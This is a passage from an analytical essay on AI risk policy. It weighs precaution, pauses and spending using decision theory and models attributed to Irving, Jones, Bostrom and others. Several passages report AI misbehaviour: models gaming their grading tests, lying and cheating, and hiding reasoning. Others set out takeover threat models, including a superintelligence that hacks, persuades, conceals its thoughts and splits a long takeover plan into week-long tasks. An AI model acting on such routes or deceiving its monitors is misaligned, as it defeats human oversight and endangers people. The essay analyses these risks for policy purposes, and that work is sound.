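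A compromise often does well under minimax regret. Suppose slower development with strict testing has a value of 9 if AI is weak, −40 if it is strong and hostile, and 70 if it is strong and beneficial. Its regrets are 1, 20 and 30, so its largest regret is far below the largest regret of either other option. The strong precaution would still be best under maximin. Governments can choose policies between a ban and no restrictions, and calculations that omit these intermediate policies can make the choice look starker than it is.

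Sunstein proposes no fixed rule. He would use maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and taking the precaution sacrifices little. A society that spent whatever it took to remove every uncertain catastrophe could run out of money for dangers that are 90% likely. He says two standard examples of risks that called for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. That is also a reason for caution about Tokson's precedents. Still, he concludes that where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, strong measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable, including for AI.

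### Imprecise probabilities and options nobody can rank

People who find maximin too gloomy and a single probability too precise can use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that ordinary probability theory seems to give people more definite attitudes than their evidence supports. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) quotes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody could sensibly say that the chance of toothpaste coming next is 37.2%, and many philosophers think a rational person could give a range instead.

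A common way to decide with a range is to prefer an option only if it is better at every probability in the range. In the two-case version of the table, precaution would be better for a range of 5% to 20%, because the whole range is above 3.6%. For a range of 1% to 20%, the two options would be incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good.

If two jobs are equally good, adding a free lunch to one makes it the better job. But if two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one may not make it better than the other, which philosophers call insensitivity to mild sweetening. With a range of 1% to 20%, precaution is somewhere between 2.17 worse and 13.6 better than proceeding. If its value rose by 1 in every case, it would still be somewhere between 1.17 worse and 14.6 better.

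Anthony DiGiovanni used this point against Chappell in a comment on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. Some philosophers argue that we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions. Chappell replied that this possibility doesn't affect which action is better, because any credence in a view that does tell us what is good will settle the question. His reply works if being clueless means giving an action an expected value of exactly zero. A 99% credence in zero and a 1% credence in +5 average to +0.05. DiGiovanni objects that cluelessness may instead mean having an imprecise expectation. If the 99% goes to a view on which the value is anywhere from −10 to +10, the average is anywhere from −9.85 to +9.95, so the action is still neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

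In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), DiGiovanni asks whether we should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is more likely. This could undermine the second premise of the argument for precaution if people can give only a wide range of credences for each level of strength. But the effect depends on the precaution. The cheap precaution above was worth taking at any probability over 0.2%, so it is worth taking at every probability in a range of 1% to 20%. A wide range mainly weakens the case for precautions that are expensive or might backfire.

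Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, because ranges can lead them to make bad sequences of choices. Suppose someone announces two bets on whether superintelligence will be strong and then offers them one after the other. The first pays $15 if it is strong and costs $10 if it isn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But for someone whose probability of strong superintelligence ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet is worth anywhere from −$7.50 to $10 and the second anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, so the rule lets them refuse each in turn.

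Defenders of ranges can answer that anyone who knows both offers are coming should plan for them together, but governments rarely do. A government could refuse to fund safety work this year because AI might be weak, then refuse to use AI next year because it might be strong and hostile, and end up with neither the protection nor the benefits.

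## Irving's even odds and acting before the disputes are settled

Geoffrey Irving thinks governments will have to act on AI before anyone can show how dangerous it is. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the Zero Energy test. He is now chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to study the alignment of superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He gives this rough estimate because several basic debates about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

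Irving's argument for precaution depends on when our ignorance will end, because anyone who expects good evidence soon has a reason to wait for it. Chappell's argument would work equally well if our ignorance lasted forever.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay on the news site Newsroom America, Irving thinks a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: breaking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He says companies already train their models for abilities very close to these.

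Zero Energy and the persuasion experiments tested the first two skills, with very different results. The list includes no laboratory or weapon, so the system would presumably have to get those by hacking machines or persuading people. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that this would be enough to kill everyone. Concealment is the most worrying of the four skills for anyone who would rather wait, because a system that can hide its intentions can also hide the evidence they are waiting for.

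### The open disputes

Irving discussed several of these disputes with host Tom Reed in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026. One dispute is about timing. AI models are best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and nobody knows how quickly they will master tasks that need judgment. Irving thinks the gap is small because companies can keep buying or generating data on the harder tasks. His most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, but he thinks it could take 10 or 20 years and hopes it will.

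Another dispute is whether good behaviour will carry over from today's models to much stronger ones. Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a sudden shift somewhere above human level, where nobody has any data. He remembers a DeepMind model called Sparrow that avoided racism when it answered factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems.

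Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and better models may generalise better. Evidence from newer models is mixed. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also started to praise dictators, which suggests that bad traits develop together. But OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour spread too, and Irving counts this among his few reasons for hope.

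All the leading companies plan to have AIs supervise other AIs once humans can no longer check the work, but people also disagree about whether this can succeed. One proposal is to have two AIs debate a question in front of a judge. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen them. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and the honest debater could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other methods of supervision would probably run into the same problem.

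Nobody knows how precisely developers have to get a superintelligence's goals right. If a system with nearly the right goals would help correct the remaining errors, getting them roughly right might be enough. If much more precision is needed, Irving expects us to fail. He accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns, but thinks they set in far above the level of a superintelligence.

### Even odds or a wide range

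An open debate doesn't by itself support a figure of 50%, because the figure depends on how much someone trusts each side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates that range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone who trusts Yampolskiy and the median superforecaster, who gave 0.38%, equally would get an average of about 50%. If they gave Yampolskiy only a tenth of the weight, they would get about 10%.

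Irving's disputes are also several questions rather than a single yes-or-no question. As with the separate domains of strength, the overall probability of catastrophe depends on whether all of them must turn out badly or only one.

His 50% must also cover the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in the relevant period. If there is an 80% chance that somebody does, a total risk of 50% implies a risk of 62.5% once it exists. So Irving leans towards the pessimists. In the interview, he argues that any system that plans well will look for resources and try to stay in operation, because these help with almost any goal. He also knows of no strong argument that a model that cheats in small ways would stop when it could cheat in large ones.

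The forum post *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that doubt about an argument for disaster needn't make anyone much more optimistic. This answers critics who might say that someone so unsure of his own reasoning should be more hopeful. The post advises critics to offer concrete reasons for hope, such as evidence that countries could agree to hold off for 40 years. That is fair, but pessimists should give concrete reasons too. Without them, the open debates support a wide range of probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about single probabilities apply to 50% as much as to 1%.

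The difference hardly matters for some decisions. In the invented choice between proceeding and precaution, precaution was better at any probability above about 3.6%, if we left out the case where strong AI turns out to be beneficial. Irving's estimate could be ten times too high, and Irving would still be right to recommend that precaution.

### Irving's case for a pause

When Reed asked when to slow down, Irving said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right date in the past. He describes three levels of government action. Any country can build its own defences against AI-assisted hacking, biological attack and perhaps persuasion. Governments could also arrange a pause of a few months just before anyone trains an especially dangerous model, so that companies could move resources into safety. The most ambitious step is a treaty in which several countries agree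 to a longer slowdown.

Irving wants more time mainly because the safe methods may be the slow ones. During a pause, companies might be able to use a training method that is two to ten times slower, but a company in a close race would be unlikely to choose it. He also thinks a slowdown is more feasible than it sounds, because fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could bring one about. He would accept rules that affected Chinese and American companies somewhat unequally.

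Irving isn't worried that a pause would stop economic growth, since businesses could spend years learning to use existing models. He admits that better models would do more. His argument doesn't establish the economic cost of a pause, which is a question for economists. He has no settled view on whether governments should restrict research, chips or the release of models.

The short pause fits badly with the rest of his argument. To pause just before a dangerous training run, governments have to know that one is about to start. Irving expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligence. If he is right, governments would have to either pause well before they were sure they needed to or agree beforehand on a measurable trigger.

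### When waiting is better

People often do better by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when a project can't be undone and better information is coming, its planners should require more than a barely positive expected profit before they start. For example, a town that waits a year to decide whether to flood a valley can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

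Both sides can use this reasoning. Nobody can recover the money or time spent on a needless precaution, which is a reason to delay the precaution. Extinction is also permanent, which is a reason to delay the AI.

We can compare the two using the payoffs from the earlier invented choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is strong and hostile, and otherwise it is weak. If AI is hostile, an unprepared government ends up 80 worse off than if it had prepared. A government that takes a needless precaution loses 3. Let q be the probability that a government that waits recognises the danger in time to take the same precaution with the same effect.

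- **Acting now** has an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.
- **Waiting** has an expected loss of 0.2 × (1 − q) × 80 = 16(1 − q).

Waiting is better if 16(1 − q) is less than 2.4, which means q is above 85%. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of hostile AI.

| Chance that AI is strong and hostile | Expected loss from acting now | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 0% |
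| 5% | 2.85 | 29% |
| 10% | 2.70 | 66% |
| 20% | 2.40 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 96% |

At 1%, these numbers don't justify the precaution, so waiting is better even if no warning ever comes. For waiting to be better at Irving's 50%, a government would need to be almost certain of a timely warning.

A q of 85% is demanding because somebody has to notice the danger, the people in charge have to believe it, and they have to act before it is too late. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, q is only 73%. Each would need a chance of about 95% to bring q just above 85%.

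The calculation also assumes that a late precaution works as well as an early one. If a late precaution prevents only nine tenths of the loss, the government still loses 8, and waiting is better only if q is above 94%. If the remaining loss is more than 12, acting now is better even when a warning is certain to come.

The case for waiting gets stronger as the loss from a needless precaution grows. If that loss is 10 instead of 3, a q of 50% is enough to justify waiting. If it is 20 or more, waiting is never worse. These figures leave out the beneficial case, in which a long pause would also delay whatever good a strong AI could do. A 20% risk can therefore justify taking some precautions now, such as better monitoring, while postponing a long pause until there is more evidence.

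### How much warning to expect

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, publishes some of the best evidence about warning. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially, doubling over periods of similar length.

Suppose the horizon doubles every six months. If the best model can manage a day's work now, the best model in two years will manage 16 days' work. Many laws take that long to pass. A steady trend gives governments some warning, because anyone can see roughly where it leads, but very little time to respond. There is less evidence about tasks that need judgment. Irving says he would like to look up a similar curve for those but doesn't know of a website that has one, so rapid improvement could be harder to notice.

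A short time horizon isn't enough to safely rule out a long plan to take power. Reed put a version of the opposite argument to Irving, attributing it to Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind. On this argument, models shouldn't learn to attempt a takeover that takes years, because companies train them mostly on tasks that take a week or perhaps a month. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument", since a model could spend a week writing a plan that takes several years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. He concedes that models may turn out to be too poor at long-term planning for this to work.

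Warnings about abilities are also easier to get than warnings about goals. Current models misbehave in small ways but haven't taken over the world, and Irving thinks this may reflect their abilities more than their goals. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal its goals either. He points out that people often guess an answer and work out the reasons afterwards, and he thinks models do the same.

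Models' limited ability is a real protection, but the growth in their time horizons suggests it is weakening. A company that relied on it would need to know when it was gone. Without a reliable way to check a model's goals, it is hard to claim an 85% chance of recognising the danger in time, though the dangers that appear as models get stronger might be easier to see than today's.

In the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may leave themselves no time to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a scenario that would make the dilemma much worse, in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into ten years while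 people and institutions make decisions no faster than before. At that pace, leaders would have about 31 hours to handle a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days.

### The case for correcting course

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that people will have time to correct their mistakes. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep making safer. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and it is consistent to want safe systems without expecting extinction.

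Narayanan and Kapoor give a more specific reason in *AI as Normal Technology*. Before anyone trusts an AI with important decisions, it will have to do well on less important ones, and a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense will fail there first. They also expect businesses to adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities improve, which would leave time to notice problems.

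Some of the evidence supports them. According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Developers also fix some of their mistakes, as Pinker would expect. Irving told 80,000 Hours that companies have sometimes produced models that lied or cheated more than earlier ones, and then had to correct the training. Some of these faults reached the public before the companies fixed them.

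Irving replies that trial and error works much better for making AI capable than for making it safe. Developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, sometimes trained versions that looked superhuman against copies of themselves but then lost badly to a person. They noticed, changed something and tried again. He asks us to suppose that 20% of attempts at superintelligence produce a model that doesn't work well, and 20% produce one that takes over the world. A company can try again after the first kind of failure but not after the second. If each new generation carried an independent 20% risk of takeover, the chance of at least one takeover in five generations would be about 67%.

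The 20% is only an illustration. The argument also depends on a failure that comes without a smaller warning first. Pinker's side can say that a model with bad goals would probably have done something visibly bad before it became that strong. Irving agrees that this has already happened. Companies have tried hard to stop models from gaming the tests that grade them, and the models they release still do it. He takes this as evidence that developers can see a problem for years without understanding it well enough to fix it. If he is right, people could get plenty of warning and still fail to correct course.

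Irving does think rivals could catch some failures. Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader of the US Senate, could decide when to hold a vote, so he watched senators come and go and called the vote when enough of his opponents had left the room. An equally shrewd opponent could have pointed this out and had the rule changed. Irving thinks people could similarly set AIs to expose one another's tricks, and that we can watch an AI far more closely than anyone could watch Johnson. This would work only if the watching AIs were not hiding something themselves.

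Gradual progress can still be fast. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the world economy would probably double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That is gradual compared with a machine becoming all-powerful overnight, but far faster than anything governments have dealt with. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that if nobody slows down, Christiano now sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

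Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI will advance, but less than one might expect about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an explosion in AI ability before 2029 that makes AIs more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Both think the situation calls for a serious plan in either case, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. If, for illustration, an AI of this kind had a 25% chance of being hostile, Erdil's estimate would imply a 5% risk and a 50% estimate would imply 12.5%. With the payoffs used above, waiting would be better for Erdil if q was above 29%, and for someone at 50% only if q was above about 74%.

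Patel opens the page with a remark from the debate: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This is a good practical reason to delay a pause. Governments may win support for only one long pause. If they use it before the public sees the danger, voters may refuse a second one when it would do more good. Irving would say that the public may never see the danger in time. Who is right depends on q, which governments can raise by paying for better monitoring and outside tests. With a 20% chance of hostile AI, raising q from 70% to 90% cuts the expected loss from waiting from 4.8 to 1.6, below the 2.4 from acting now. Anyone who wants to wait therefore has a strong reason to pay for the monitoring first.

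## Jones's estimate of how much precaution is worth

Better monitoring is much easier to approve if it takes a few million dollars than if it takes a tenth of the economy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much it would make sense to spend. He admits that the question first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by going out and working less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

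### The price of a one per cent risk

American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP a year. Someone who counts only people already alive should pay no more than this to remove the whole risk.

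No programme would remove the whole risk, so Jones also needs to estimate how well the spending works. His assumption amounts to this formula, where k is the total amount spent, measured in years of GDP:

**remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵏ]**

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, with φ and ξ both at 50%. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

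Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how this percentage changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
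| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that America should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

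### Counting all ten years

These shares look too high by Jones's own calculations. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years takes about $134,000 from each person. In his baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The earlier calculation also set a limit of 12% a year for removing the entire risk, so 15.8% can't be the right amount to spend on removing a third of it.

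The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula treats the whole decade as one period of spending but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look a tenth as expensive as it is. The simulations appear to use the same formula, so their average of 8.1% is probably too high as well.

The next table applies Jones's baseline to the earlier invented example, treating every catastrophe as an extinction. The last column corrects the formula by counting all ten years of spending.

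| Credence that superintelligence is weak | Total risk | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8% | 38% | 14% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 33% | 8% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 18% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.13% | 0% | 0% |

After the correction, the first dollar repays itself only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will be weak should then spend nothing, but only if ξ is 50%. Nobody has measured ξ, and a value of 50% implies that the first $31 billion would remove less than a two-thousandth of the risk. The first billions might achieve far more, since few people have worked on the problem so far.

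Jones also gives a quicker estimate, assuming that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, he gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. Counting all ten years reduces this to about 0.18%, or still about $56 billion a year. Jones's conclusion that people should spend far more than they do now may therefore still hold, but it depends at least as much on how effective the spending is as on how large the risk is.

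### The break-even rule

A research budget uses up money, while a pause also postpones whatever good the technology would have done. A rule that covers both is to take a measure if

**risk removed × loss from catastrophe > cost + value of the benefits delayed**

If the total risk is 8.8%, a measure that removes a fifth of it lowers the risk by 1.76 percentage points, so it is worth up to 1.76% of what is at stake. Valuing a life at $10 million, that is $176,000 for each American, or about two years of GDP per person. If superintelligence is 90% likely to be weak, the same measure is worth about 0.25% of what is at stake, or $25,000 for each American. That would still justify an enormous research programme, but it might not justify a ban that kept useful AI from everyone for decades.

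To apply minimax regret, we must also put a value on these benefits, which depend on how strong the superintelligence is as much as the danger does. A superintelligence that could reverse ageing is presumably one of the stronger kinds, and reasons to doubt that AI will be able to overpower us often apply to its ability to cure us as well.

### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks the benefits should take priority. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. Nobody at the time could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers could reasonably expect to do so by continuing their work. They had no such grounds for expecting to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar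 compares the control problem to the battery. He argues that the first AI agents will be clumsy, so their makers will notice and correct bad goals long before the agents can do great harm.

He thinks the remaining risk is too unlikely to justify delaying benefits such as better cancer treatment. He compares accepting it to going for a morning jog, which briefly raises the chance of a fatal heart attack but is still good for most people.

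The jogger is following the break-even rule, and Agar is right that a small risk can be worth taking. But a jogger with an 8.8% chance of dying would stay at home or see a doctor first. So the comparison works only if the risk is very small, and Agar relies on developers correcting clumsy agents in time to keep it small. This was easier to believe in 2016, before AI agents broke into the Zero Energy network and companies spent years failing to stop models from gaming their tests.

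Agar also says that people should take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. But he objects to delay because he thinks it would postpone the solution to the control problem along with everything else.

### Longer lives against greater wealth

Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, has recently made a stronger case than Agar's for accepting the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

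His simplest model includes only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

This result depends on how much the technology could do. Bostrom's limit would fall to 33% if it added only 20 years to people's lives, and to about 5% if it added two. Someone who expects a fairly weak superintelligence therefore can't rely on the 97% limit.

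People also accept much less risk for wealth than for longer life. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated the highest risk of immediate extinction that a well-meaning planner would accept if AI raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. That risk depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a 45% risk if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. The drop is steep because, when θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life. Growiec and Prettner think most of the evidence puts θ above 1.

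In a talk the same year, Jones (2025) similarly reported that planners with θ at 2 or 3 would accept a risk of 2% or less for faster growth alone, but even at 3 they would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates. Only the medical benefits therefore justify a large risk, and they come mostly from the stronger kinds of AI.

### The price of a year's delay

Bostrom concludes that waiting is sometimes better than launching superintelligence immediately, because launching may become safer. In his model, waiting is better as long as safety work saves more lives each year than are lost to ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years.

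The first of these delays seems far too short. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so that they have an average of 40 years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. When the risk is 20%, a year of safety work that removes a tenth of it saves an expected 2% of everyone alive. During that year, 0.76% would die of ordinary causes, and a fifth of them would have died in a catastrophe anyway. Waiting is clearly better, and at the actual death rate it would stay better for about 11 years, or somewhat less as today's population ages.

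Bostrom's framework also leaves out future generations, as he acknowledges. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to this omission and to Bostrom's silence about consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a few people would make the choice about superintelligence for everyone. Haggstrom thinks they should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few years would hardly affect most of them.

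Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he summarizes its practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most from the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while the developer waits, but reduces the risk added later by 0.201, because better computers then get the developer through the dangerous stages faster. That reduction disappears if the pause starts after about month 13.

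The disagreement is about what happens during the pause. Keeping a very capable system is dangerous because it might escape or someone might steal it, so a late pause makes sense only if researchers learn enough from the system to make up for that danger. Both works acknowledge that an early pause is also risky, since unused computing power may accumulate and make progress dangerously fast once the pause ends.

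### Research, a pause and a ban

The break-even rule allows a direct comparison of these measures. In the invented example, there is a 31.5% chance that superintelligence is strong or overwhelming and doesn't cause a catastrophe. Suppose that it would prevent all 62 million yearly deaths in those cases and none otherwise. A year's delay would then result in about 20 million more deaths in expectation, or 0.24% of everyone alive.

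The table compares three measures, again with invented numbers:

- **Research** removes a hundredth of the risk, costs $100 per American and delays nothing.
- **A one-year pause** removes a tenth of the risk and costs $5,000 per American, apart from the delay.
- **A 30-year ban** removes nine tenths of the risk and costs $100,000 per American, apart from the delay.

Each figure is the net benefit as a percentage of what is at stake, so 1% is worth 82 million lives, or $100,000 to each American.

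| Measure | Weakness 30% likely | Weakness 90% likely | Weakness 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +0.09% | +0.01% | +0.0003% |
| One-year pause | +0.59% | +0.04% | −0.04% |
| 30-year ban | −0.22% | −0.89% | −0.99% |

Research is worth paying for in every column, though only barely in the last. The pause does far more good than research if strong systems are fairly likely, but it isn't worthwhile for someone who is 99% sure that systems will be weak. The ban isn't worthwhile in any column, though it loses only 0.2% in the first. It would gain 3.4% there if superintelligence prevented only half of ordinary deaths, and counting future generations would raise its value further.

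Greater confidence that superintelligence will be weak shrinks the danger and the benefits lost to delay in the same proportion. In every column, then, a year's delay is worth the lives lost to it if it removes more than about 2.7% of the risk. In the last column, the case against the pause is its direct cost, which stays at $5,000 however weak superintelligence turns out to be. Someone who doubts the strength of AI should therefore object to a pause because of its immediate expense and disruption rather than the benefits it would postpone.

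These figures assume that the measures work. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own head start, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer with a six-month lead and finds that it can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it, though this estimate depends partly on an assumption about how fast rivals catch up. A longer pause would need the rival's agreement.

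### When stopping serves a country's own interest

Irving wants several countries to agree to a slowdown, and critics often answer that each country would do better by continuing to race. Jones thinks AI companies are in a similar position, a prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by racing whatever the others do. To change the incentives, he suggests both taxing AI chips to pay for safety research and adopting international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

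*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both countries. If the winner is a country that paused, the risk is zero.

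A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the rival is pausing, a state does better to pause as well when

**C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1**

The rival's chance of winning means its chance when both states make the same choice. B is how much racing improves a state's own chance of winning.

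Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and B is 1.5, as in one of the cases Roussel and colleagues examine. C must then be at least 1.6, so each state will keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For a state to pause while its rival races, C must be at least 8.9. The model therefore has three outcomes for equal rivals:

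- **C below 1.6:** both states race.
- **C between 1.6 and 8.9:** each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- **C above 8.9:** both pause, whatever they expect from each other.

When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the other state races to overtake it.

A government that regards extinction as only twice as bad as supremacy is good would be in the middle range, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the threshold for a mutual pause to about 0.8. Strength also matters here because a weak superintelligence would presumably give its owner less of an advantage, so governments would have less reason to race for it.

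The 15% risk estimate is less secure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers gave a median of about 5% for human extinction, while between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. These answers are compatible with 15%, but also with much lower figures. If the risk is 1.3% and the boost from racing stays the same, C must reach about 30 for a mutual pause to be stable. Roussel and colleagues' formula doesn't show this because it makes the boost from racing shrink along with the risk.

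The model also makes a mutual pause look too attractive. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the full prize, so in the model nobody loses anything by waiting. Including the deaths during the delay that superintelligence might have prevented would raise the thresholds, especially for a long moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, and so closer to the point where stopping would suit them. They cite polls, expert statements and official actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But the next president revoked that order in 2025, so governments' fears can also fade. In the middle range, both states would already rather pause together than race, so greater fear isn't necessary. But each still needs a way to check that the other's largest data centres are idle, which research on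 inspection could provide without delaying AI.
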